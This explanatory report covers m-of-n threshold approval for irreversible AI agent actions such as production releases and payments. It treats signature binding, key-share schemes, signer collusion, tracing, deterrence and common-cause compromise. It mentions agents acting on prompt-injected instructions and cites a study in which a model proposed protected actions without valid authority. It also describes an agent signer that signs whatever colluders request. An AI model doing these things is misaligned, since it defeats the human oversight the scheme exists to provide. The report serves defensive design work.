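# Threshold approval for AI agents: collusion among signers and compromise of the signing infrastructure

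## What is a threshold approval scheme, and what does it promise for an AI agent?

A threshold approval scheme, also called an m-of-n scheme, allows an action only after at least m of n named parties have authorised it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example, any three of the five parties can approve an action. Governments use similar rules for releasing nuclear weapons, and companies use them for large transfers out of the treasury. The aim is to ensure that no single person or stolen key is enough to cause an irreversible action.

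Threshold approval has a new use with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model runs commands, calls other services and moves money. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) lists irreversible operations for which agents now hold credentials, including releasing payments, replacing production credentials and deleting data. An agent can do these things by mistake, or because somebody has hidden instructions in a document it reads (prompt injection). A threshold rule lets an organisation delegate the work to an agent without letting it carry out the last step itself.

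This report uses the example of a software company whose agent writes code, tests it and prepares releases. The agent may not put a release into production unless any three of five people approve it. The agent requests the release. An approver, usually a person but sometimes an automated reviewer, judges whether it should happen. A signer holds a key, or a piece of one, and signing with it counts towards the three. The executor is the program that checks the approvals and then deploys the code. Approver and signer are often the same person, and many problems arise when they are different.

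### Signatures, digests and action binding

A digital signature is a short string that the holder of a secret key computes from a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms, which generate the key pair, sign a message with the secret key, and use the public key to check whether a signature is valid for a message. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for robots that take their plans from a language model, gives the usual security requirement: an attacker who has obtained signatures on messages of their choice still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. More precisely, any attacker with realistic computing time has only a negligible chance of success, and that chance shrinks very fast as keys get longer.

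Signing software normally signs a digest of the message, which is a fixed-length string that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from an input of any length. Nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same digest. When the message is a structured description of an action, two honest computers must turn the same description into the same bytes to get the same digest. Designers therefore fix a canonical encoding, which specifies details such as field order, spacing and number format. Chepuri and Srivastava also put a fixed label before the encoded text so that nobody can pass off a digest from another protocol as a robot's mission.

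Action binding makes an approval valid for one exact action by having the approver sign a digest of that action. For the release, the action's description might name the repository, the exact build, the target servers, the requesting agent and the version of the approval policy. If the agent swaps the build after the third approval, the digest changes and all three signatures fail. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for payments by people, organisations and agents, has the same property for bank transfers. Changing the beneficiary account changes the digest, so the transfer needs a new decision. The component that communicates with the payment system also recomputes the digest itself instead of relying on one from the requester.

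The digest alone does not prevent reuse. If the company deploys a release, finds a fault and rolls it back, the old approvals still match the faulty release and could be used to deploy it again. Schrock therefore has each approver sign a record containing the digest, a random number for one-time use, an expiry time, the policy version and the name of the system that will act on the approval. The executor must also keep a list of the authorisations it has already used, because otherwise a signature could be reused until it expires.

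All of this shows only that somebody with the right key signed these exact bytes, not that the release is safe or the description is sensible. Chepuri and Srivastava make the same point about their signed missions.

### Three architectures that look alike from outside

If three of the five approvers agree to the release, there are three quite different ways to turn their agreement into something the executor will act on. The phrase "3-of-5 approval" can describe any of them.

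In a multisignature scheme, each of the five approvers has a separate key. The executor keeps a list of the five public keys, receives signatures on the digest, and counts how many valid ones come from different keys on the list. *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026) proposes this arrangement for agents. A coordinating service carries requests to the approvers and returns their answers. It holds none of their keys, so an intruder who takes it over can delay or withhold a request but cannot forge an approval.

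In a threshold signature scheme, the single signing key exists only as shares. In a three-of-five scheme, for example, five holders have one share each, and any three can jointly produce one ordinary signature. The executor checks that signature against a single public key, so it needs no special support for threshold signing. This is convenient when the executor is an older system that accepts only one signature.

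In the remaining architecture, approvers log in and click a button, and a server stores the clicks. When the count reaches three, the server signs the request with its own key or calls the deployment system with its own credential. According to Schrock, human approval today typically works this way, as a click in a workflow tool that is stored in a database the tool's operator can alter. Kumaresan describes much the same practice and adds that in many designs the service that asks for an approval could also fabricate it. The three clicks have no cryptographic connection to the signature, so only software enforces the threshold. Version 0.1 of *counter-sign* had a weakness of this kind, because anyone who controlled the coordinating service could forge receipts. Version 0.2 deliberately breaks compatibility so that verifiers reject version 0.1 receipts.

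| | Separate keys | One key in shares | Recorded approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret keys | Five, one for each signer | One, which exists only as five shares | One, on the server |
| What the executor checks | Three valid signatures from different keys on its list | One signature | One signature or credential |
| What enforces the "three" | The executor's counting rule | The mathematics of the shares | The server's program |
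| Smallest theft of secrets that authorises a release | Three keys | Three shares | The server's one key |

Real products can combine features of both columns. *Provable Compliance* (2026) describes a payment file that needs two approvers. The system issues a one-time credential for the payment only after both approvals specify the same digest. The credential works only for that payment, an improvement over a general password. But if the component that makes the payment receives only the credential, it has to rely on the issuing service to have counted the approvals correctly. An auditor could later discover a miscount from signed approvals in the archive, but this would not stop the payment.

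The arrangement with separate keys also relies on a program to count the approvals. An attacker who controls the executor defeats any of the three architectures. With separate keys or key shares, however, no other machine along the route can forge an approval.

### How shares can hold a key

Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a secret in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general m points determine a curve whose highest power of x is m − 1. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, draws a random curve of this kind whose value at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each holder one other point on the curve.

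A 2-of-3 scheme with the secret 5 shows the whole method. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The dealer draws a random slope, say 3, and so gets the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x.

The three shares are f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. If the first two holders pool their points, (1, 8) and (2, 11), they can see that the line rises by 11 − 8 = 3 for each unit of x. Its value at x = 0 is therefore 8 − 3 = 5, which is the secret. Equivalently, f(0) = 2·f(1) − f(2) = 16 − 11 = 5. The first and third holders can also recover the secret, since the slope between their points is (14 − 8)/2 = 3, and 8 − 3 = 5.

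The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret. From the share 8, the holder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 8 modulo 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, and if it were 12, the slope would be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely however much computing power the holder has. This depends on the modulus, because with ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, the holder would know that the secret was less than 8.

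For the 3-of-5 rule, the dealer uses a parabola, f(x) = s + ax + bx², with random a and b, and hands out five points on it. Three points are enough to solve for the three unknowns, but two are consistent with every possible value of the secret s. Real keys are far larger than 5 and need a similarly large prime in place of 17, but the procedure is the same.

In the plain form of Shamir's method, somebody must collect three shares and rebuild the key to use it, so one machine briefly holds the whole key. Threshold signature schemes avoid this by letting the holders compute a signature from their shares without rebuilding the key.

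### The formal promise

The central promise of both separate keys and shared keys is that nobody can forge an authorisation while fewer than m signers are corrupt. Cryptographers define this as a game in which the attacker picks up to m − 1 signers and receives all their secrets. The attacker may also get the honest signers to sign other actions and study the results. The attacker wins by producing a valid authorisation for an action that no honest signer agreed to sign. The scheme is unforgeable if every realistic attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. In the example, a thief with two of the five keys and a complete archive of old approvals still cannot authorise a release that none of the other three signers agreed to sign.

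Some papers use t for the number of signers an action needs, while others use it for the number of corrupt signers the scheme tolerates, in which case t + 1 must sign. The company's 3-of-5 rule has t = 3 under the first convention and t = 2 under the second, so anyone who copies a setting from a paper should check which convention it uses.

Protection weakens before an attacker holds enough keys to approve an action alone. An attacker with c keys needs only m − c signatures from honest signers. A thief with two of the company's five keys in effect turns 3-of-5 into 1-of-3, so the thief needs to deceive only one of the remaining three people, such as whoever is most tired. The threshold also affects availability, since the company can lose two keys and still deploy, but any three people can block a release by refusing to sign.

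Experiments on agent systems have so far added little to this, because the result follows from the definition as long as the code counts correctly. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) presents a signed record of a human decision about whether a halted agent may resume, with an extension that requires k different registered people to sign the same content. Under a two-signature rule, the verifier accepted none of 2,000 attempts made with a single captured key. This is a useful test of the software, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to capture a second key after the first, which is what a company would most like to know.

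The promise also covers only authorisations, not the agent's conduct. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) states that the threshold "bounds proof construction, not model obedience". In that study, Nemotron, a language model from Nvidia, proposed protected actions in 40 to 50 per cent of cases in several sets where nobody could have built a false but valid proof of authority. An agent under a 3-of-5 rule may therefore keep asking or trying to deploy. The rule protects production only if the executor rejects any request without three valid signatures. When a request has them, the executor cannot independently check whether what the approvers believed about the release was true.

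### What a gate has to check

Counting three valid signatures is not enough to establish a quorum. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) is a good checklist of what an executor should verify before it treats a set of human approvals as a quorum, but it has no standing as a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A single author at one company, EMILIA Protocol, Inc., wrote the draft, which is dated September 2026 and expires in March 2027. No group within the Task Force has adopted it.

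The policy for an action names the number of approvals, the roster of eligible people with their roles, and the time allowed. Given a well-formed policy, the main checks are these:

1. Every signature is valid. Each approver signs on their own device through WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, and the device must have verified its user. One bad signature fails the whole set.
2. Every signature covers the digest of the same action, namely the one that the executor is about to perform.
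3. Every approver is on the roster for this action, in the right role. A perfectly good signature from an employee who is not on the list does not count.
4. The approvers are different people, and none of them initiated the request.
5. The keys are different. Without this, one device key under two names would count twice.
6. The number of approvers who pass reaches the threshold.
7. All the signatures fall within a set time of the first one, by default 900 seconds. A short window gives an attacker who already has some approvals less time to go after the rest.

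The verifier must return "not satisfied" on any failure and on any input it cannot read. A policy may also require people to sign in a fixed order. Up to the third revision, Schrock had each approver sign a link to the previous approver's record but not to the previous signature, so somebody could prepare all the records in advance and collect the signatures in reverse order. The current revision corrects this by having each approver sign a digest of the previous approver's completed signature.

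Several of the checks establish less than their names suggest. The test for different people only compares identifiers in a directory, and Schrock relies on the authority that runs the directory to ensure that different identifiers belong to different people. The time window check compares the times written in the records, which may not be when anyone actually signed. The source of the policy matters even more, because an attacker who can supply the policy along with the signatures can choose one that requires only a single approval from an accomplice. Schrock therefore requires the executor to get the policy, the digest and the directory from its own authenticated sources, and to repeat all the checks even if a coordinating server has already run them.

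The evidence comes from verifiers in three programming languages that must agree on shared test cases. All three come from the same team, so Schrock counts their agreement as a check on consistency, not as independent confirmation. Nobody has formally proved the new ordering method, and the draft does not claim to stop a full quorum of people who conspire.

### A quorum of people and a quorum of keys

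Schrock also distinguishes a quorum of humans from threshold custody of a secret, two things that marketing language tends to conflate. Suppose the company splits its deployment key among five servers, any three of which can produce a valid signature, and each server contributes its share whenever it receives a well-formed request. A release can then be signed without anyone having looked at it, because combining m of n shares proves only that enough shares were combined. Schrock therefore forbids implementers to describe such custody as EP-QUORUM authorisation unless every share holder also goes through the separate ceremony of approving the action.

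Conversely, somebody who clicks "approve" in a workflow tool is an approver but not a signer, because the server holds the only key.

Safe provides shared accounts for digital assets in which several owners must sign a transaction. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* recommends settings of 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7, with the agent as one of the signers. Because the agent signs whatever it proposes, a 2-of-3 account needs the consent of only one of the two humans, and a 3-of-5 account needs two of the four. That may be reasonable for small payments. But a company that adopted the 3-of-5 setting for its releases would get two human approvals, whereas it would get three under Schrock's rule, which bars the initiator from approving. The executor would also differ, because Safe's threshold is part of the account on a blockchain, while a deployment pipeline is a program that the company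 runs and its administrators can change.

Other designs for agents apply threshold terms to different kinds of rules. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), when an assistant agent makes the request, a release needs signatures from the assistant and either the human requester or an underwriter. The paper calls this 2-of-3 with a mandatory signer. It is not a strict m-of-n threshold, in which any m signers are enough, because the human and the underwriter cannot release anything without the assistant. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) has a panel of evaluators vote on a proposed change. The number of approvals needed rises with the risk, some evaluators hold a veto, enough rejections reject the proposal, and undecided proposals get further review. The rule covers who must approve a change but does not specify which keys, if any, are used to sign the votes.

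In at least one project, joint approval was only planned. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a protocol for recording which human stood behind an agent's task, deferred M-of-N authorisation to version 0.2. In version 0.1, one person issues a signed token and the next person issues another that refers back to it, so the approvals are sequential. The project has since moved away from controlling actions. The October 2026 draft, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), states that a token confers no authority and that no service may grant or refuse an action because of one. An executor that followed this rule could use HDP to find out afterwards who had approved a release, but not to hold the release back until three people had approved it.

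## Can m colluding signers be stopped, traced or deterred?

An m-of-n scheme protects against an attacker who controls at most m − 1 signers. If three of the company's five approvers agree to put a malicious release into production, they can approve it without forging a signature or breaking into any software, and the executor will deploy it.

### Why the rule cannot exclude them

Better cryptography cannot stop m colluding signers. A usable 3-of-5 scheme must accept the signatures of any three honest approvers on any release they choose. The executor's check depends only on the policy, the digest of the action and the signatures. Three conspirators can follow the honest procedure with their own keys on their own devices and produce what three honest approvers would have produced, so a check that rejected the conspirators would also reject the honest approvers.

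The executor could still reject the release for another reason, for example because it alters a file that no release may touch. Such a limit can be valuable, but it stops the attack regardless of how many people signed. Raising the threshold to four only means the conspirators have to find a fourth person.

Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft acknowledges that a quorum prevents one stolen key or one malicious approver from authorizing an action alone, but does not defeat collusion among the required number of people, coercion of all of them at once, or one person who controls several enrolled identities. The draft forbids implementers to claim that a quorum is collusion-proof. A quorum does allow attribution, since every colluder signs the exact action with a key enrolled in their name. Schrock describes this as a deterrent and an aid to auditing.

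Recruiting is risky for conspirators because someone they approach may refuse. In Schrock's design, an approver can sign a denial, which is final for that authorisation, and whoever decides on the action can treat the denial as evidence against it. This helps only if a conspirator sends the real request to an honest colleague. If the conspirators sound people out privately first and send the request only to those who agree, there will be no signed denial.

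### Bribery, coercion and duplicate identities

The three signers do not need to share a plan or even know about each other. An outsider can pay or threaten each of them separately. A passkey device uses a fingerprint or PIN to check that its owner is present, but it cannot check that the owner is willing. Even the chain of ordered signatures in Schrock's draft does not prove that anyone approved voluntarily.

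Bribery and coercion call for different remedies. A company can make bribes less attractive by raising the chance of getting caught or the penalty. Heavier penalties do little when someone threatens an approver's family, because the threatened harm is far worse than the penalty. Keeping approvers' identities secret from outsiders helps more against coercion, but it conflicts with some of the accountability measures described below.

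Duplicate identities reduce the number of people needed to reach the threshold. An employee who controls two of the five enrolled identities needs only one accomplice to satisfy a 3-of-5 rule, and an employee with three needs none. Only careful enrolment can prevent this, because somebody with two phones has two keys and so passes the executor's check for different keys.

*Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) makes the same distinction in its model, where several participants may belong to a single entity with a single set of interests. The model is meant for an open system that anyone can join under a new name. A company can more easily check that each signer is a different person, because it can compare each enrolment with an employment record and hand over the device in person. Contractors, forgotten accounts and automated reviewers make this harder. If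 two of the five approvers are review programs and one engineer administers the keys of both, that engineer has two votes.

### Coalition sizes when the agent holds a key

Under an m-of-n rule, m signers can approve an action, and n − m + 1 signers can block it by refusing, since only m − 1 then remain. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of signers, raising m makes wrongful approval harder and obstruction easier.

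| Rule | Signers needed to approve | Signers able to block | Humans still needed if the agent holds one key and an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-7 raises the number of corrupt signers an attacker needs from three to five, but three signers can still block every release, including an urgent security fix.

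The last column matters because people do give agents keys. Safe recommends the three settings in the table and also advises having more signers than the threshold requires, so that the account survives the loss of a key. Safe says nobody can compromise such an account by persuading the agent to carry out a malicious transaction, which is correct for an outsider who controls only the agent.

Suppose instead that the attacker is one of the two human signers on a 2-of-3 account and can also give the agent instructions. The attacker asks for a payment to an accomplice, the agent proposes and signs it, and the attacker adds the second signature without the other human taking part. Protection then depends entirely on the agent refusing the request, although the threshold was meant to avoid relying on the agent's judgement.

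A company that wants k human approvals must set the threshold at k + 1 if the agent holds a key. It could also leave the agent off the list of signers and treat its proposals as requests, which is easier to explain to the people involved. A 2-of-3 rule with three human signers would then require two human approvals and still tolerate one lost device. If the agent is one of the three signers and the company revokes its key after an incident, both humans must sign everything until someone replaces the key. Safe warns that collecting approvals can take minutes or hours, so companies may be tempted to choose the setting that requires the fewest humans.

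### What the colluders hold afterwards

The architectures compared in the previous section differ sharply once m signers collude. With separate keys, three colluders who approve a malicious release produce three signatures on it, and the executor's log contains their names. They must sign again for the next release. If the company removes one of them from the executor's list, the other two can't meet the threshold. Colluders might also sell their secret keys, if their devices allow it, but every signature the buyer makes will still be traceable to them.

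Three holders of key shares can do something worse by pooling their shares once to reconstruct the signing key. Anyone with a copy can then sign any release later without contacting the holders. Action binding doesn't help, because it limits what one signature authorises, and a person with the key can sign a new digest for every new action. Dismissing the colluders doesn't help either, because the key works until the executor stops accepting the matching public key.

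The signature also does not identify who signed. Schnorr signatures are a common type that lets signers add their contributions together. When signers use shares of a key, *Efficient Accountable Multisignatures* (Poelstra, 2015) calls the result "signer indistinguishable", meaning that every group able to sign produces signatures that look the same. To anyone who does not know how the key was set up, they also look like the signatures of one ordinary signer.

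A 3-of-5 rule allows ten groups of three. If a rogue release were signed with a shared key, the company could not tell from the signature which group was responsible, or whether a thief had obtained the whole key. The records of the normal signing system would not help if the colluders had rebuilt the key on a laptop. All five holders would be suspects, and the innocent ones could not clear themselves cryptographically.

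### Signatures that name their signers

One way to trace colluding signers is to make every signature reveal who made it. *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, 2001) first formalized this idea. In its schemes, any subgroup of a larger group can sign a message efficiently, and the signature provably reveals the subgroup's members to anyone who verifies it.

Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022), call a scheme of this kind an accountable threshold signature and add that one quorum must not be able to frame another. Their example is a bank in which three of five executives must authorise a transfer. If the transfer proves fraudulent, the signature identifies the three who authorised it. The simplest such scheme is the arrangement with separate keys, which Bitcoin users have long relied on. Its drawback is that the signature and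 the work of checking it both grow with the number of signers. That matters on a blockchain, where space costs money, but it hardly matters to a company that checks a few releases a day.

Accountability conflicts with privacy, however. An organisation that keeps digital assets on a public blockchain would reveal its threshold and its signers with every transfer, so a briber would know how many people to approach and which ones. Boneh and Komlo give a similar reason for hiding the threshold when several machines share a web server's key, since an attacker who sees the threshold learns how many machines to break into.

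Their compromise makes the names visible only to a tracer. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The signers produce an accountable signature that names them.
2. A combiner, which collects their contributions, encrypts this signature so that only the tracer can read it.
3. The combiner attaches a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces anyone that the encrypted text contains a valid signature by enough signers, without revealing who they are or how many the rule requires.
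4. The executor checks the proof and acts on it.
5. If the action later proves fraudulent, the tracer decrypts the signature and reads the names.

The full construction needs safeguards beyond those in this outline. A dishonest combiner can expose the signers but cannot forge a signature or attribute one to people who did not sign. The organisation controls the level of accountability through the tracing key, which it can publish so that everyone can see who signed or destroy so that nobody can.

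The compromise requires longer signatures. A signature must be at least n bits long to encode which of the n signers took part, and signatures in Boneh and Komlo's schemes are much longer. For five signers, the simpler of their two efficient versions produces a signature with 9 group elements and 15 other numbers, whereas an ordinary Schnorr signature has two values. An older executor that supports only ordinary signatures also cannot check the proof, so the company loses the main convenience of splitting one key into shares.

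Someone must also hold the tracing key, and if one of the three colluders has it, tracing fails when the company needs it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* that Boneh and Komlo assume one honest combiner and one honest tracer. The 2023 scheme instead requires a set number of notaries to cooperate before anyone can trace a signature, and it runs the tracing inside protected areas of a processor.

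But the signers choose the notaries themselves. The design includes a proof that shows they chose enough authenticated notaries, but not whether those notaries would help investigate the signers. A company that used the scheme to guard against collusion by its own staff would do better to appoint the notaries itself, perhaps from its auditors and board.

This reply works fairly well when the signers are salaried employees. A bare public key on a blockchain may not be traceable to anyone, but a company knows where its approvers live and what they signed when they joined. It can dismiss or sue them, and a prosecutor can charge them. The company also has little need for the mathematics of the elaborate version, because its executor is an internal system and the public never sees the signatures. It can hold approvers accountable with separate keys and a log they cannot alter.

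Tracing identifies the signers whose keys produced a signature, but this doesn't prove that they chose to sign. Boneh and Komlo also propose using it to find which of an organisation's machines an attacker has compromised, and a trace looks the same whether the signer colluded or was hacked. An approver who took a bribe can therefore claim that malware on their laptop made the signature. The company needs other evidence to answer that claim, such as records from the device or a bank.

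### Tracing shares that holders sell

A buyer may also collect key shares one at a time from people who never meet. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) starts from such a market. Alice has divided a secret among n servers, and Trudy advertises a payment of $100 to every server that helps her obtain it. She publishes a function for each server to apply to its share, and asks for the result rather than the share itself. The function may encrypt the share or remove anything that could identify the seller. Trudy also has a program, the reconstruction box, that outputs the secret when given enough of the results.

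Even if Alice obtains all this material, she can't prove anything in court. Under Shamir's method, Alice knows every share because she is the dealer, so she could have applied Trudy's functions herself to frame a server. The threat of legal action therefore wouldn't deter a seller who understands this.

Goyal and colleagues remove the immunity by building each share from two parts. One is known only to the holder, so Alice could not have faked it. The other is a share of a second secret that Alice knows but no single holder does, which lets her trace a leak. An algorithm called Trace takes Trudy's functions, the results she bought, the reconstruction box and Alice's own records, and has a reasonable chance of identifying a seller and producing evidence, which a second algorithm, Judge, checks. Even if Alice conspires with all the other holders, she has only a negligible probability of producing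 convincing evidence against an honest one.

The scheme can deal with up to m − 1 holders who pool their shares before selling, but not with a full quorum of m. A full quorum can rebuild the secret without a buyer or a reconstruction box, and Goyal and colleagues accept that tracing then becomes meaningless. They also leave open the case in which the sellers and the buyer run a joint computation that outputs only the secret. Their published construction requires a threshold of at least four, so it would cover a 5-of-7 rule but not 2-of-3 or 3-of-5.

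Later work has concentrated on the same situation, in which fewer than m holders offer their shares for sale. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) proposed schemes for it. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that a seller could defeat the tracing in every earlier scheme with an easily designed reconstruction box, and offers stronger definitions of traceability and new constructions that meet them. Anyone who buys a product with "traceable" shares should therefore ask which definition it satisfies.

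Traceable sharing could help the company against an outsider who buys two shares from its staff and steals the third. Employees have reason to fear evidence that a court accepts, since their employer already has a contract to enforce. But the company first has to obtain Trudy's material, through an undercover buyer or a police seizure. Even then, the evidence shows only that a share leaked, so the employee can again blame an intruder.

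### Rewarding the colluder who informs

Evidence can also come from one of the colluding signers. This is attractive because, according to a notice published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, IACR (2025), participants in a blockchain can detect and punish someone who openly breaks the protocol but often cannot detect someone who quietly passes on information.

In 2024, Dziembowski, Faust, Lizurej and Mielniczuk proposed secret sharing with snitching, which is meant to ensure that illicitly reconstructing the secret leaves proof against someone who took part. The guarantee holds only if there is no large coalition of parties who trust one another.

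Mutual trust makes collusion simple. Three people who trust each other completely can type their shares into one computer, and none of them will report the others. People who distrust each other won't risk handing over a share first. They need a procedure that protects each of them from the rest, and the scheme's designer may be able to make taking part in that procedure leave evidence. Strangers who each run one server on a public network may well distrust each other in this way. Five colleagues who have worked together for years, share a manager and perhaps dislike their employer are much closer to the trusting coalition that the guarantee does not cover.

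Yakira and colleagues use deposits to make colluders distrust each other. Before taking part, every participant pays money into an escrow, which can be a program on the Ethereum blockchain. If someone proves to the escrow that participants colluded, it rewards the informer and confiscates everyone else's deposit. The colluders then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by betraying the rest.

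Suppose, for illustration, that three of five holders could each earn $60,000 by selling the key. All five have deposited $50,000 each in an escrow that pays an informer $150,000 out of the other four deposits. A conspirator who expects the others to keep quiet gets $150,000 by informing and $60,000 by going along. One who expects a betrayal wants to report first to avoid losing the $50,000 deposit. Since all three can work this out beforehand, none of them has much reason to join.

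With the same figures, if one person secretly holds three of the five seats, they have nobody to betray and the dilemma disappears. They can even rebuild the key and then report the collusion from one seat. They forfeit two deposits, $100,000 in total, and collect $150,000, making a $50,000 profit at the expense of the two honest participants. The reward therefore has to be small enough that nobody gains by informing on themselves, but large enough to break up a real conspiracy.

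Little of this transfers directly to employees. Yakira and colleagues treat participation as an investment in which people accept some risk to their deposit for an expected profit, but few employees would post a large deposit to review releases. Confiscation also penalizes honest participants who knew nothing about the plot. An investor might accept that risk for a high enough return, but a company could hardly fine two innocent approvers because three colleagues sold a key.

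A company can still promise leniency and a reward to the first conspirator who comes forward with proof, much as competition authorities do with cartels. This gives each conspirator a reason to doubt the others and places no burden on innocent signers. It works less well among close friends, and informing may be the most dangerous choice for someone under threat.

### How large a penalty has to be

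All deterrence depends on the colluders expecting to lose more than they gain, and it is easy to underestimate the gain. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, calculate the necessary penalty when a group sells a capability that continues to work after the sale. Let v be what the capability is worth to the group in each round, where a round might be a week. Let δ, a number below 1, be today's value of a dollar that arrives one round later. If the capability never expires, the sale is worth

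v + δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = v/(1 − δ).

The group has a reason to sell unless its exposure, meaning everything it stands to lose, is at least v/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.95, that minimum is 20v, so a company that based the penalty on a single week's gain would make it twenty times too small.

Within the model, the condition is both necessary and sufficient. Lin and colleagues assume that a leak becomes public and ends the colluders' part in the system, so a group can leak only once and chooses only when. No strategy makes a profit if the exposure is at least as large as the value of a leak at every possible moment. Otherwise, the group can profit by behaving honestly until a moment when the leak is worth more than the exposure, and selling then.

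Lin and colleagues work through a case in which one round is worth $50,000:

| How long the leaked capability works | Exposure needed to deter the sale |
|---|---|
| One round | $50,000 |
| Four rounds | about $185,494 |
| Forever | $1,000,000 |

They then suppose that tracing succeeds 40 per cent of the time and leads to a fine of $500,000. For a group that cares only about its average outcome, this is equivalent to a guaranteed loss of $200,000. That is enough to deter the sale of a capability that lasts one or four rounds, but it is a fifth of the loss needed to deter the sale of a permanent one.

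The paper is mainly about committees that decrypt blockchain transactions, but it extends the argument to threshold signatures, where colluders sell the ability to act. A long-lived signing key is worth money in every later round, even if each signature carries a label that restricts it to one purpose. Three holders of key shares can therefore sell something close to a permanent ability to sign, whereas three signers with separate keys, on devices that do not release them, can sell only the signatures they make.

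That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of separate keys. A malicious release could install a back door that benefits the attacker for months, so a single approved action may be worth far more than one week's v. Lin and colleagues exclude forged actions that change which actions are possible later, such as installing a back door. Action binding limits how many actions colluders can authorise, but not how much damage each one can do.

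Estimating v is difficult in any case. Lin and colleagues test their formula with profits from 196,691 attacks on Ethereum traders, in which the attacker places one trade before the victim's and one after it. The median profit was $24.07 and the largest was $20,084.01, more than 800 times as much. These figures don't measure the price of a rogue software release, but they suggest that a penalty based on the typical case could be far too small in the rare case that attracts a buyer.

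Besides deposits, Lin and colleagues count legal penalties, lost future earnings and damage to reputation as exposure, and employees face all three. The members of a colluding group share the gain, so it should be compared with the sum of their exposures. If the key is worth $1,000,000 to any group that can rebuild it, each signer under a 3-of-5 rule must have about $333,000 at stake, and each signer under a 5-of-7 rule $200,000.

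Suppose that each approver would lose $400,000 in earnings and legal penalties if the company identified them. Three approvers who are certain to be identified would lose $1,200,000 in total, which is enough to deter them. If the company has only a 40 per cent chance of identifying them, because the signature names nobody, their expected loss falls to $480,000, less than half of what deterrence requires. Splitting the key into shares thus raises the value of what the colluders can sell and lowers their expected punishment.

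Several assumptions in this calculation are doubtful for real people. A fine deters an employee only up to the value of what they own, though prison may deter them more. An employee about to retire or leave the country has less to lose than the average suggests. If the buyer uses the key discreetly and nobody notices the leak, the colluders keep their jobs and can leak again. Lin and colleagues point out that the requirement for permanent reuse would then apply even to capabilities that expire after one round. They also show that a charge for each compromised round, at least as large as that round's value, deters the sale however long the key lasts. Damages that grow with the harm act as such a charge until the employee can no longer pay.

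An agent that holds a key has no salary, savings or reputation to lose, so its signature helps the colluders without increasing the total they have at stake. At the same $400,000 per person, three human signers have $1,200,000 at stake under a 3-of-5 rule. If one of the five signers is an agent that does what the colluders ask, they need only two humans, who together have $800,000 at stake, less than the $1,000,000 the key is worth. Under Safe's 2-of-3 setting, they need only one human, who has $400,000 at stake.

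## Do m signatures mean m independent compromises?

Collusion requires signers to agree to betray the company, but an intruder can compromise them without their agreement. A 3-of-5 rule stops an intruder only if breaking into one signer makes it little easier to break into the next. If a single break-in captures three signers, the executor receives three valid signatures from three different keys, and the rule protects the company no better than a single password would.

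A common-cause compromise is a single intrusion or fault that captures several signers at once. Even a small chance of one can outweigh every other risk in the calculation.

### How a small common cause changes the arithmetic

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of compromising each signer in a given year, and that success with one has no effect on the others. There are ten ways to choose three signers out of five, so the chance of compromising exactly three is

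10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.11%.

Adding the small chances that four or five signers are compromised brings the total to about 0.12 per cent. A single signer has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, so the 3-of-5 rule reduces the risk about 43-fold.

Now add a 1 per cent chance of one intrusion that reaches everyone, perhaps through the software that manages the company's laptops. The total is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 1.1%.

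About nine-tenths of the risk now comes from the common cause, and extra signers do almost nothing about it:

| Chance of an intrusion that reaches everyone | 3-of-5 falls | 5-of-7 falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5% | 0.62% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 1.11% | 1.00% |

Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-7 makes the independent part of the risk about 190 times smaller, but the total falls only from 1.11 to 1.00 per cent. Halving the common-cause part while keeping the original five signers lowers the total to 0.62 per cent.

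A common cause can matter even if it affects only some of the signers. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an intruder takes over an account that controls only two of the five signers. The intruder then needs just one of the other three. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one is. The shared account more than doubles the total risk, from 0.12 to 0.26 per cent.

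Signers can also fail together because they face the same bad conditions. Suppose each signer has a 3 per cent chance of being compromised in nine years out of ten, but a 23 per cent chance in the tenth, when a determined group targets the company. The average is still 5 per cent, but the probability that a 3-of-5 scheme is compromised is now about 0.86 per cent, seven times the original figure. Raising the threshold to 5-of-7 reduces it to about 0.09 per cent, because the intruder still has to break into each signer separately, which would not be necessary if the signers shared a system.

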